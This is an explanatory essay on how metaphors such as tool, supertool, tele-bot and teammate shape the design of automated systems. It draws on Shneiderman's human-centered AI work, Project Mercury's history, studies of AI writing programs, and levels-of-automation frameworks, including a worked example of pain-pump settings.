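# Teammate, tool, tele-bot and supertool: how metaphors for automated systems shape their design

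## The four framings and where they come from

A design metaphor is a familiar thing or role that engineers use to decide, or to explain, how a machine should behave and look. Four appear throughout the debate over automated systems: the tool, the supertool, the tele-bot and the teammate. "Tool" and "teammate" are ordinary words, while Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, uses "supertool" and "tele-bot" for the designs he prefers to machine teammates.

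When a rescue service sends out a small camera drone to look for a missing hiker, one engineer may describe the drone as a tool, a flying camera that an operator steers with two sticks. Another may call it a supertool because its software holds it steady in wind and marks warm spots in the picture, under settings that the operator can change or switch off. A third may call it a tele-bot because it works far away while somebody at a screen chooses the search area and takes over when necessary. A fourth may call it a teammate, a member of the search party that covers its own strip of hillside, reports what it finds, and revises its plan as the people on the ground move. The aircraft may be identical in all four cases, but the engineers will build different screens and controls for it, and the operator will have a different job.

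### Automation, control and awareness

In human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, automation means a machine performing a function that a person could otherwise perform. Human control is a person's ability to start, steer, limit, stop or undo what the machine does. Shneiderman argues that more automation need not mean less human control, and he maps the two on separate axes.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, were a case of automation without adequate control. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of Shneiderman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes software meant to prevent stalls. The software was receiving data from a faulty sensor and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots, who did not know how to override it, tried to pull the nose up.

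Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes while a machine handles the moment-to-moment operation. For example, Shneiderman (2022) notes in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* that homeowners are happy to let a thermostat regulate the temperature minute by minute, but they want to set hourly or daily temperatures themselves and choose when to switch from heating to cooling. NASA runs its Mars rovers the same way. The rover steers around obstacles and keeps its antenna and solar panels well pointed, while controllers on the ground choose destinations and deal with equipment failures.

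A supervisor who does not know what the machine is doing cannot intervene sensibly, which explains the interest in situation awareness. This means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The three parts come from a 1995 theory by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, uses the theory to model the machine's processing as well as the person's. For a drone operator, the first part might be reading that the battery is at 20 per cent, the second knowing that this is not enough to bring the aircraft home against the wind, and the third working out roughly where it will come down.

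### Who acts, who decides and who answers for the result

A tool is a device that a person operates for a bounded purpose, and that person is responsible for the results. Someone using a tape measure, or flying a drone entirely by hand, also takes nearly all of the actions and makes all of the decisions.

A supertool is a highly automated tool whose actions the user can still predict, steer and reverse. It does much of the work and makes many small choices that the user never sees. Shneiderman often uses the example of a digital camera. The photographer chooses the composition, zoom and moment, and is responsible for the picture, while the camera's algorithms set the aperture, colour balance and focus and reduce hand shake.

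A supertool differs from an ordinary tool in where the user's control comes from. A hammer is predictable because it is simple. When a device makes hundreds of choices by itself, its designers have to restore predictability with previews, adjustable settings, an undo command or a switch that turns the automation off. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) gives two modest examples: sliders that let listeners steer a music recommender, and checkboxes that narrow a search in an online shop. Without the sliders, the recommender would be just as automated but would hardly be a supertool.

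Shneiderman himself uses "supertool" more loosely than that. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, he counts microscopes, telescopes and bulldozers among the familiar supertools. A simple telescope contains no automation, so the word sometimes means little more than a tool that makes its user far more capable.

A tele-bot is a remotely operated device. The operator decides what it should do and may leave some of the immediate steps to it, and the operator and their organisation are responsible for the result. Shneiderman counts drones as tele-bots even though they can hover, return to their take-off point or follow a series of GPS waypoints without help. He also includes the da Vinci surgical robot, in which a surgeon guides the instruments from a console. The distance between operator and device can be very short, as with the da Vinci, or hundreds of millions of miles, as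 with a Mars rover.

A teammate is a machine treated as a member of a team, with its own role and work that depends on other members' work. Team members divide the tasks by role, and the machine makes some of the decisions, so it might start a task unasked or propose a change of plan. It is harder to settle who answers for the result, though advocates of the idea do not necessarily give the machine that responsibility. Xu, who describes AI systems as both tools and possible collaborators, insists that people keep the leadership and the ultimate authority. If so, the main difference from a tele-bot, which has to carry out its operator's directions well, is that a teammate must also fit its work to what everyone else is doing.

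A system can fit more than one of these definitions. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) notes "considerable overlap" among Shneiderman's metaphors. The article in The Next Web lists financial software among the tele-bots, but Shneiderman calls the Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data system, a supertool. He also hopes that users will come to appreciate good tele-bots as supertools. It is therefore safer to treat the four terms as descriptions that a designer can adopt, and to ask what each would lead that designer to build.

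### Licklider's colleague and Engelbart's clerk

The disagreement is much older than Shneiderman's vocabulary. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took a position between two others. One was "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from an earlier writer named North, in which the operator supplies all the initiative and direction and the machinery only extends an arm or an eye. The other was artificial intelligence, in which machines would eventually do the thinking alone. Licklider expected a long interim between the two, and he borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology to describe it. He wanted people and computers to be coupled about as tightly as a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree.

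It bothered J. C. R. Licklider that people using the computers of his day had to formulate the whole problem in advance. He imagined someone trying to direct a battle this way. They would formulate the problem today and spend tomorrow with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then deliver a sheet of paper 20 feet long, after the battle was over. He wanted to be able to think with a computer as one thinks "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

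Licklider had also kept a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting figures into comparable form, and plotting graphs or instructing an assistant how to plot them. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but his division of labour follows from it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle very improbable situations. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run the simulations, draw the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. A computer might also evaluate possible courses of action, but he gave it "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching.

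Two years later, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI, took the person as his starting point. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined his aim as increasing someone's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. He argued that people already extend their abilities by four means: artifacts, language, methodology and training. A computer is only one artifact, so better hardware alone would not be enough. He proposed improving the whole system of a trained person with their equipment, concepts and methods.

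His example is an architect designing a building for a steep hillside on a screen about three feet on a side. The architect makes every design decision, and each one appears on the screen. The architect points at two spots on the site and reads off the distance and the difference in height, then enters a floor slab and some walls, looks at the result, and adjusts it. When the architect checks for sun glare, the computer works out that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

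Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of work on people and AI, traces the whole split to these two texts. On this reading, Licklider leads to the teammate, while Engelbart leads to the tool and, much later, to Shneiderman's supertool. This describes the later camps well enough but fits the original texts less well. Tong calls Licklider's partnership "co-equal", yet Licklider kept the goals and the final judgement for people, "at least in the early years". Engelbart, supposedly the founder of the tool tradition, calls the architect's computer his "clerk", which is a human job, and has the architect coax it into showing a perspective view. The two men differed less than the labels suggest. Licklider wanted the machine to help work out what the problem was, and thought that machines might one day outdo the human brain at most of its functions. Engelbart was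 asking how much more a person could do with better means.

### Two goals for AI and four pairs of metaphors

Shneiderman took a side long before he named these framings. In early 1997 he held several public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who promoted software agents that could act without being asked because they had information about their users' interests. Shneiderman argued for software that gives users a high level of understanding and control.

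His 2020 paper *Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals* generalized from that dispute. He argued that some AI researchers aim to emulate people by understanding human abilities and building machines that match or exceed them, while others aim to build useful applications. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of his work, Shneiderman (2022) considers both goals, which he by then called "science goals" and "innovation goals", valuable, but argues that problems arise when ideas from one are carried over to the other. A research group studying human gait has good reason to build a robot that walks, but a company that wants to move boxes would be wrong to assume that its machine should look and behave like a warehouse worker.

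The paper described four places where ideas from emulation mislead product makers, and used a pair of metaphors for each. The book kept the four pairs but changed most of the names. The book's web page, *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), lists the new names as chapter titles.

| Emulation, 2020 paper | Application, 2020 paper | Emulation, 2022 book | Application, 2022 book |
|---|---|---|---|
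| Intelligent agent | Powerful tool | Intelligent agents | Supertools |
| Simulated teammate | Teleoperated device | Teammates | Tele-bots |
| Autonomous system | Supervisory control | Assured autonomy | Control centers |
| Humanoid robot | Mechanoid appliance | Social robots | Active appliances |

The first pair contrasts software that thinks like a person with powerful automation that adds to what a person can do. The second contrasts a cooperating partner with a device that someone directs remotely. The third pair concerns oversight. According to the article in The Next Web, a control center gives its staff information-rich panels, feedback on every action and an audit trail they can use to reconstruct what went wrong. The fourth pair concerns whether a machine looks and behaves like a person. A cash machine does a bank teller's work without resembling a teller, and Shneiderman wants most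 appliances to be designed the same way. The reviewer for HFES marks his preferred half of each pair, which is always the application side.

Some of the new names changed the idea a little. "Teleoperated device" suggests a machine that moves only when its operator's hand does, which describes a Mars rover badly, whereas "tele-bot" allows for the steps that the rover performs alone. The change from "supervisory control" to "control center" replaced an arrangement between a person and a machine with a place that has staff and displays. "Mechanoid" described only a shape, while the "active" in "active appliance" at least hints that the appliance does something by itself. The names did not all change at once. The outline of a June 2021 talk, which Shneiderman reproduces in his overview, has supertools and active appliances alongside the older "tele-operated devices".

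Shneiderman did not reject AI methods inside the machine, so the table is not a list of things to build and things to avoid. The 2020 paper was partly a search for compromise designs, which the book calls combined designs. Shneiderman describes these as devices that take limited but proven features from the teammate models and put them under direct or remote human control. The camera is one example, since its algorithms do skilled work while the photographer keeps control of the picture. Navigation apps are another. They use machine learning to propose routes based on traffic conditions, but the driver can still choose the scenic one. Speech also seems to be a feature he would accept, because he names voice interfaces as the one success of human-like design among consumer products.

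He was firmer about the word "teammate" itself. In a passage that Tong quotes, he asked for a shift "away from portrayals of intelligent autonomous teammates" and towards tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices. The book gives three objections. Computers bear no legal or moral responsibility, so unlike a team's human members, they cannot answer for what it does. Designers who copy a human colleague neglect features that only computers have, such as huge databases, superhuman sensors and displays packed with information. Finally, the people who use the machines do the creative work, and they also repair and improve the machines.

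The responsibility argument is about law and morals, so no performance test would settle it. The argument from machine abilities is a prediction about designers. Shneiderman supports it with the example of a rescue robot whose makers turned its video into text messages for the operators, who would have learned more, and faster, from the video itself. That does sound like a poor design, but one example is weak evidence that the metaphor produced it, and researchers on human-AI teams contest the charge. The creativity argument depends on a comparison between people and computers that can go out of date, a possibility Licklider allowed for in 1960.

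All three objections are aimed at designers. Shneiderman writes that users "should feel fine about describing their computers as teammates". Shneiderman (2020) expected some readers of *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* to challenge his ideas and others to refine them, and left validation to later quantitative and qualitative research.

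## How a metaphor becomes a design

In objecting to "teammate", Shneiderman assumes that the word designers use for a machine affects what they build. If he is right, this probably happens in four steps. Designers first use the metaphor to give the machine a role, such as colleague or remote camera. They then work out what the machine has to do in that role. Those requirements lead them to choose some controls and displays over others. Finally, they judge the product by how well it fills the role, so they would test a machine designed as a colleague differently from one designed as a camera.

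A metaphor can shape a design without anyone on the team noticing. Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton (2022), in *Metaphors for designers working with AI*, point out that metaphors highlight some ideas and obscure others. A team that leaves out an override switch may never have discussed including one.

### The rescue robot, step by step

A team could reasonably arrive at Shneiderman's rescue robot, which sent its operators text messages instead of video. Suppose the engineers think of the robot as a member of the search party. People who go into a collapsed building report back to the others, so the engineers require the robot to recognize what is in front of it and describe it. They then need a message window on the operator's screen and software that turns camera images into sentences. When they test the robot, they check whether its reports are accurate and easy to understand, so a robot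 that sends "person under table, left side of room" passes.

Engineers who thought of the same machine as a tele-bot would treat it as the operator's remote eyes and hands. They would require that the operator can see what is in front of the robot with as little delay as possible, and would probably build a live video feed, a camera the operator can turn and zoom, and a map of the robot's position. They would test how quickly operators find the casualty. The text-only robot might do badly on that test, because an operator cannot notice anything the software leaves out, such as dust falling from a cracked beam.

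The last step matters most because engineers who choose a poor display can discover their mistake in testing, but not if they only test whether the messages are good.

Researchers in computational creativity, who build software that composes, paints or writes, are similarly divided over how to test it. In *God, Servant, Master or Friend?*, Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust describe one camp that treats the software as a collaborator and evaluates the user's experience of working with it. This camp's products include LyricStudio, which helps people write songs. Another camp treats the software as a creator in its own right and evaluates its process or output. Its best-known system is the Painting Fool, whose developer hopes people will one day take it seriously as an artist. LyricStudio could do well on the first camp's test by delighting songwriters, even if it had never produced a whole song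 worth hearing.

Calling a robot a "teammate" need not lead engineers to choose text messages, though. Human searchers send each other video, so engineers who took the metaphor seriously could have asked for video too. A weak radio link would also explain the choice of text, because text takes far less data than video. In that case the engineers would have chosen text whatever they called the robot.

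### Passengers and pilots in Project Mercury

Project Mercury, the NASA programme that first put Americans in space, is much better documented. In the popular version of the story, the seven astronauts learned that their capsule would have no window or manual control, and they demanded both.

The engineers had already been disagreeing about the astronaut's role, largely because some came from aviation and others from missiles. Throughout 1959, engineers at the Army's missile agency in Huntsville, which supplied the Redstone rocket, thought of the astronaut as an "occupant" or "passenger". Missiles carry no pilot, so missile engineers had spent twenty years developing automatic controls. Joachim Kuettner, who had worked on both aircraft and missiles, later observed that in aviation the person aboard is part of the machine as well as someone to protect, and that aviation had never needed a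 fully automatic emergency escape. The Huntsville engineers wanted one, and proposed sensors for the rocket's attitude, rotation, electrical supplies and engine pressure. If any reading went outside set limits, the capsule would separate and come down by parachute, without any decision by the astronaut.

Most of the engineers in NASA's Space Task Group, which ran Mercury, had a background in aeronautics and generally wanted the astronaut to be as active as possible. Charles Mathews, a member of the group, presented the plans for the orbital mission in January 1960. He mentioned the pilot's role only at the end, but he listed eight jobs, including controlling the capsule's attitude, firing the retrorockets and deploying the landing parachute if necessary. Each job requires a control within reach and some way of knowing when to use it.

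The capsule changed accordingly during 1959. Engineers added two semi-automatic control systems to the fully automatic and manual ones, according to *This New Ocean*, a history published by NASA (Swenson, Grimwood and Alexander, 1966, chapter "Machine-Rating the Men"). They also added handles and pull rings that let the astronaut carry out virtually every automatic function of the mission by hand.

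The astronauts did argue for this. In October 1959 Donald Slayton, one of the seven, complained to an audience of test pilots about military men who wondered whether a "college-trained chimpanzee" might do as well in space as a pilot. But the dates do not fit the story of a rebellion. According to NASA's chronology of the programme, a review board inspected a mock-up of the capsule in March 1959 and told the manufacturer, McDonnell, to put handles, actuators and instruments within easier reach of the pilot. The astronauts did not report for duty until 27 April. At another review in May, test subjects in fully pressurized suits could not reach any of the circuit breakers, which was a good reason to move them whatever metaphor the designers had in mind.

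The story about the window also needs correcting. *Seven Astronauts-In-Training*, a part of the same chapter, credits the astronauts' specialist assignments with "some direct effect" on the redesign of the suit, cockpit layout, hatch and window, which falls short of a demand that NASA had to meet. The first astronaut to fly, Alan Shepard, already had a porthole 10 inches across, according to *Results of Inflight Pilot Performance Studies for the MR-4 Flight*. The next capsule had a window directly in front of the astronaut, with a view about 33 degrees high and 30 degrees wide. In the normal orbital position, the Earth filled two thirds of the window and the rest showed the sky above the horizon. Engineers who later reviewed Mercury's displays judged the window more versatile and reliable than either the periscope or the attitude instruments.

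The choice between passenger and pilot was one of several influences on the capsule's design. By mid-1960, the developers had had so much trouble with automatic systems that they had lost much of their faith in them and begun to think it might be simpler to train people. Edward Jones, McDonnell's chief psychologist, argued publicly that treating the astronaut as an integral part of the system would make the mission more likely to succeed. An engineer could accept that argument on grounds of reliability without caring whether anyone called the astronaut a pilot. The flight plan, however, required automation. NASA and the Army had decided in March 1959 to launch the first Redstone flight with nobody aboard and the second with a primate, so the capsule had to be able to fly and return without a human pilot.

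The designers of the next capsule, which became Gemini, went further and made control by the pilot the normal method. The number of relays fell from 220 to 60. James Chamberlin, who led the design, had a more practical motive than the pilot metaphor. He remembered Mercury's automatic sequencing as "the root of all evil". Both programmes used the word "pilot" and had manual controls, but the engineers also had other reasons to want those controls.

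### One writing program with three faces

Software designers can change metaphors far more easily than builders of space capsules can. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) first examined how companies present AI programs for creative writing. In May 2024 they found 45 writing programs through Google and two Reddit forums. They kept the nine marketed to creative writers and added ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Grammarly because they were popular. After exploring each of the 12 for an hour, they identified three ways companies present them.

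| Presentation | Found in (of 12) | Typical interface parts | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-like | 7 | Chat window, persona icon, first-person pronouns, text that appears as if someone were typing | Converses and revises with a partner |
| Tool-like | 10 | Buttons, drop-down menus, sliders, keyword boxes for length, tone and style | Sets the parameters of the text |
| Magic-like | 9 | Wands, sparkles, very few controls | Clicks once and takes the result |

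Squibler's Smart Write feature, for example, had a slider for the amount of dialogue and a menu for the narrative perspective, while Novelcrafter's support assistant, Nia, was a cute goblin. The counts add up to 26, so many of the programs must have mixed metaphors, which a company can do by giving one feature a personality and another a set of sliders. Carrera and colleagues still judged that most of the programs were close to a single metaphor.

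The association between roles and controls in the table is partly true by definition, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a program's role shapes its controls. The researchers identified tool-like programs by their sliders and menus, so they were bound to find sliders and menus in those programs. The review also doesn't establish whether any of the companies chose the metaphor before the controls.

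Carrera and colleagues then built three programs with nearly identical functions. In each one, the writer typed a story on the left of the screen and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo added a paragraph to the end. The programs differed mainly in the panel on the right. Wordsworth had a chat window with a robot icon, and its text appeared character by character. Autowrite had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity. Magic Quill had one sparkling button, and its text faded in like the writing in the enchanted diary in *Harry Potter*. Wordsworth's chat replies came from a script, and Autowrite's menus and sliders did nothing.

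The researchers randomly assigned nine professional and nine non-professional writers to the programs, six to each, let them write for 15 minutes and interviewed them. Five of the six Autowrite users treated the menus and sliders as important means of control. One of them, an AI consultant, felt more confident because she could adjust the parameters. The sixth turned down the verbosity and creativity and noticed that little changed.

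The paper's title comes from a novelist in the Autowrite group, who was reminded of 1950s pancake mix. He said people felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the makers told them to add an egg, which the mix did not need. Autowrite's sliders were also an unnecessary step that kept users from feeling they were cheating.

Wordsworth's users tended to talk about who had contributed the ideas, such as plot points and characters, although the program could only continue the text. A comedy writer compared it with his human collaborator, who can explain why a line works, and objected that an AI "can't defend those choices". The evidence for this second finding is weaker than for the one about sliders. Non-professionals in the study generally cared more about ideas, and professionals more about style. Two of the Wordsworth users whose remarks support the finding were non-professionals,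 who might have stressed ideas with any of the three programs. Another person cited in support had used Autowrite, not Wordsworth.

The experiment randomly assigned users, so it concerns what people expect from a finished interface. Even then, some writers brought their own metaphors, and three Autowrite users talked about "prompting" it as if it were a chatbot. In the design work, though, the researchers started from three metaphors and arrived at three quite different panels for the same function, so the function alone does not determine the interface. They also found that a metaphor can lead designers to promise something the machine cannot do. They suggest that designers make sure any visible menus and sliders work, and avoid presenting the program like an agent if the writer is supposed to concentrate on wording.

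### Ten machines designed by children

People can also apply a metaphor to a design after it is made. In *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines*, Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2024) asked ten children aged 8 to 13 to invent machines that they could train. Each child worked with an adult on a large storyboard. The researchers, who were at Shneiderman's university, then sorted the designs by his four pairs of metaphors.

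Most of the designs fit the metaphors that Shneiderman prefers. The researchers classed seven of the ten as supertools, one as an intelligent agent and two as a mixture. Eight had aspects of control centers, and eight were active appliances. Kevin, 13, designed a home-security system that projected a rotating picture of his house along with the views from its cameras, which is very close to what Shneiderman means by a control center. Children who wanted to speak to their machines mostly imagined giving orders, such as "Homework time!" to turn on the lights, rather than having a conversation.

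Adrian, aged 11, was the only one who wanted something like a teammate. His robot bodyguard would read people's minds, deal with bullies and warn him when he was about to do something silly. He wanted it to have a mind of its own so that he would not have to keep teaching it, but then worried that it might turn against him.

The storyboard probably had a strong influence on these results. It had sections on how to train the machine, what mistakes it might make and how it would recover from them, and the children had trained image-recognition software in two earlier sessions. Questions like these lead almost any designer towards correction and override. A storyboard with questions about how the machine would help its friends might have produced more results like Adrian's.

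Some of the labels also fit loosely. Dwivedi and colleagues used the term tele-bot for a robot that finds, identifies and folds clothes, and for a bracelet that warns cheerleaders of a fall and inflates a mat. Neither involves much remote operation. Shneiderman's terms can describe the children's machines, but since the labels came last, they cannot have caused the designs.

### Switching metaphors on purpose

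Design teachers at TU Delft in the Netherlands have deliberately used metaphors while students were still working on a product. In *Grasping AI*, Murray-Rust, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) offered nine short exercises to 100 master's students working in 28 groups on projects for clients such as Ford and a hotel chain. In one exercise, Metaphor Shifts, students identify the metaphors they use for their system, design purely for one, then change the metaphor and try again. According to the instructions, "training" a model feels very different from "fitting" it to data, although engineers use both words for the same procedure.

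Some of the students' comments resemble the first steps from metaphor to design. One student came away with the idea of AI as "a protective agent" and said that the exercise had helped the group "find a way to initiate negotiation". A machine in that role needs some way to negotiate with people who may not want its help. Another student's group thought of data collection as ritual cleansing, which helped them choose materials. But that student said the exercise had brought no new understanding, because the group already had the metaphor.

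These are the students' own accounts, and Murray-Rust and colleagues had no comparison group. Each student group chose one or two exercises for a half-day workshop, and one volunteer from each of 12 groups later gave an interview. The workshop came in the last third of the course, and many students wished it had come earlier, when they were still looking for ideas. Their coaches, however, liked the chance to step back from a nearly finished project.

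Changing metaphors may also protect designers from fixation, the tendency to reproduce features of something they have already seen. In experiments published in 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering designers a problem, and gave some of them a sample solution as well. Those who saw the sample reproduced more of its features, including flaws. A drawing is far more specific than a word like "teammate", so the result might not apply to metaphors. Still, engineers who picture a human colleague may copy the way a colleague reports, and build a robot that sends messages when it could have sent pictures.

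### Other reasons for the same design

A metaphor and a design can appear together because a third factor produced both. The most obvious candidate is what the machine can do. Once language models could hold a conversation, a chat window became practical and "assistant" became a natural description, and neither had to cause the other. Similarly, Mercury's unreliable automatic systems gave engineers a reason to add manual controls and to call the astronaut a pilot.

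Companies also choose metaphors for reasons that have little to do with design. Pease and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2024 urged people to think of AI systems as "tools" and not "creatures". In February 2026 he answered criticism of the energy needed to train AI by pointing out that training a human also takes a lot of energy. Pease and colleagues think he used the first comparison to resist regulation and the second to deflect concern about energy.

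Regulation could work in the same way. If the law required a doctor to approve every dose from an infusion pump, engineers would have to build an approval button whether they thought of the pump as a tool or as a colleague. The manufacturer could then easily advertise the pump as a tool that keeps the doctor in charge. Anyone who compared pumps would find that those called tools gave doctors more control, but the law would have led to both the label and the control.

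A metaphor is most likely to influence a design where the system's abilities, its cost and the law leave several designs possible. A law may require an approval button without specifying what the doctor sees before pressing it, and a language model that can converse can also be controlled with sliders.

None of these studies assigned the framings to engineers at random and compared what they built, which would be the direct test of whether a metaphor shapes a design. Carrera and colleagues randomized the users, Dwivedi and colleagues applied the labels afterwards, and the students in Delft picked their own exercises.

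Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Forty teams could receive the same drone, budget and search task, with the word "teammate" in half of the briefs and "remotely operated device" in the other half. Judges who did not know which brief a team had received would record whether it built a live video feed, how an operator could interrupt the drone, which decisions the drone made alone and what the team measured in its own tests. New operators would then use each design to search for the same missing hiker. If the two groups built similar systems, the designer's choice of word would matter much less than Shneiderman thinks.

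## Dividing control between person and machine

The judges in an experiment like that would need a way to record how much each drone did by itself. Engineers have had one since the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They are best known for a list of ten levels of automation, which range from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything.

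| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full range of options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
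| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Makes every decision and acts without regard to the person |

A search drone at level 4 would propose a gully to search next. At level 5 it would fly there once the operator agreed. At level 6 it would set off after a delay, such as ten seconds, unless the operator cancelled, and at level 7 it would go and then tell the operator. On this scale, giving the machine more control always leaves the person with less. Some researchers who study human-AI teams also use a point on the scale as the threshold for calling a machine a teammate.

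The order of the levels is open to question. A drone at level 10 may do no more work than one at level 7, and differ only in what the operator finds out. The levels also don't account for whether a person can undo the machine's action. A phone that changes "teh" to "the" is at level 7 because it acts first and shows the result afterwards, but the typist can reverse the change with one tap. A drone that allows a two-second veto is at level 6, so its operator supposedly has more control than the typist, although two seconds is hardly enough time to read the message.

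Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman, who quotes the remark, calls the list "mind-limiting" and finds the same assumption, that more automation means less human control, in the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. He once made this assumption himself, advising designers in his textbook, first published in 1986, to balance automation against human control. By the sixth edition, in 2016, the advice was to ensure human control while increasing automation.

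### Four ratings instead of one

Sheridan also helped revise the scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that engineers rate four functions separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that automation not only takes over some of people's work but also changes the rest, so engineers need a sound basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

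Suppose a search drone flies its own pattern and points its own camera, so its automation rates high for gathering information. It also rates high for analysis because its software marks warm spots in the picture. It rates low for choosing an action because the operator decides which warm spot deserves a closer look, but high for carrying the action out because the drone then flies there by itself. A single number would hide these differences, since the drone is at about level 2 for the choice and about level 7 for the flying.

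Suppose another drone rates low, low, high, high. Its operator steers the camera, watches the raw video and enters each sighting, and the software decides which sighting to investigate and flies the drone there. It isn't clear which drone is more automated, because nobody has a way to weigh automated analysis against automated choice.

Shneiderman objects that even the four functions imply that full automation is the goal. This seems unfair, because the model is meant for deciding what to automate, and an engineer could just as well use it to argue for leaving the choice to a person. His better point is that all four ratings describe the machine, so a drone's high rating for choosing doesn't show whether its operator can overrule the choice.

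### A separate axis for control

Shneiderman's solution is to plot automation and human control on separate axes, with automation increasing from left to right and human control from bottom to top. Digital cameras and elevators, which have high levels of both, are in the upper right. Airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes are in the lower right because they have to act before anyone could intervene. The upper left is for activities that people want to master themselves, such as riding a bicycle or playing the piano. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are in the lower left.

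He recommends the upper right of the map for complex tasks that engineers do not yet understand well, and accepts that they can hand more to the machine as conditions become standardized. He also marks a danger zone along each outer edge, one for excessive automation and one for excessive human control. Designers avoid excessive human control with interlocks, which block an action in unsafe conditions. For example, a self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F, and a jet's reverse thrusters will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

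The supertool is the easiest of the four framings to place, because it belongs in the upper right almost by definition. An ordinary tool such as a tape measure belongs in the upper left. Tele-bots are spread across the upper half, with the da Vinci robot further left than a Mars rover because the rover does more of the work by itself.

A teammate could go almost anywhere on the two axes, partly because neither measures how well a machine fits its work to other people's. If it makes decisions that its human colleagues cannot reverse, it belongs in the lower right. Xu, who wants people to keep ultimate authority, would presumably put a teammate near the supertool. Tong places an "intelligent teammate" that keeps interrupting people at low automation and low control, near the mousetrap.

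Even Shneiderman's preferred metaphors do not all fall in his preferred corner of the map. In the slides for a 2021 talk, he gives the implanted pacemaker as an example of an active appliance, but he also puts pacemakers in the lower right of the map.

### Four ways to give morphine

Shneiderman's most useful illustration is pain relief, because the purpose stays the same in all four corners. The lower-left example is a drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine. The lower-right example is an automatic dispenser that varies the dose according to the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. The sensors, however, do not measure how much pain the patient feels.

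The upper left has a patient-guided dispenser, where the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. Hospitals already use this arrangement and call it patient-controlled analgesia. A patient could easily overdose with an unrestricted trigger, so the pump locks for a set time after each dose. The Hospitalist explains that this lockout lets the drug reach its peak effect before the patient can have more. The pump can also cap the total dose over a longer period.

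If each press delivers *d* milligrams, the lockout lasts *L* minutes and the cap is *C* milligrams an hour, the most a patient can get from the button in an hour is the smaller of *C* and *d* × 60/*L*. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists common starting settings for adults who are new to opioids, which for morphine are 1 mg per press, a 10-minute lockout and a maximum of 10 mg an hour. With these settings, the button can deliver at most 1 × 60/10 = 6 mg an hour, however often the patient presses it.

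The cap is higher than 6 mg because it also covers any continuous infusion and any extra doses from clinicians. A nurse may give 2 to 4 mg every two hours if the patient needs it, which brings the total to as much as 10 mg. The same addition gives the caps for the other two drugs in the guide, hydromorphone (1.2 + 1 = 2.2 mg) and fentanyl (60 + 40 = 100 micrograms). At these settings, the cap would therefore block the button only if a continuous infusion was also running.

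The cap matters more when a clinician programs the pump to allow larger or more frequent doses. *IV Patient Controlled Analgesia* (2019), from the American Society of Regional Anesthesia and Pain Medicine, gives typical morphine doses of 1 to 2 mg and lockouts of 5 to 10 minutes. The smallest dose with the longest lockout allows 6 mg an hour, while the largest dose with the shortest lockout allows 2 × 60/5 = 24 mg. If a clinician combined the 2 mg dose and 5-minute lockout with a 10 mg cap, a patient who pressed as often as possible would receive five doses in the first 20 minutes and then nothing for the rest of the hour.

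With a patient-controlled pain pump, the patient decides when to ask for a dose, while a clinician decides in advance how large each dose is and how often the patient can have one. The pump enforces those limits without assessing whether the patient is in pain. According to The Hospitalist, physicians need to know how many requests the pump refused, presumably because a large number suggests that the patient is not getting enough relief.

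Shneiderman's upper-right design keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a dose suited to the patient and the disease. It also explains to patients why there are limits, and connects hundreds of pumps to a hospital control center, where staff watch for unsafe use, deal with failures and review the records. In his slides he calls this a "patient-guided & clinician-monitored system".

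But its patients may not have more control than those with the simpler pump. Patients can ask for a dose with either one, but software now adjusts the size and strangers in a control center can watch. Clinicians hold most of the additional human control. A single point on the map cannot show how people divide control among themselves, which matters a good deal to patients.

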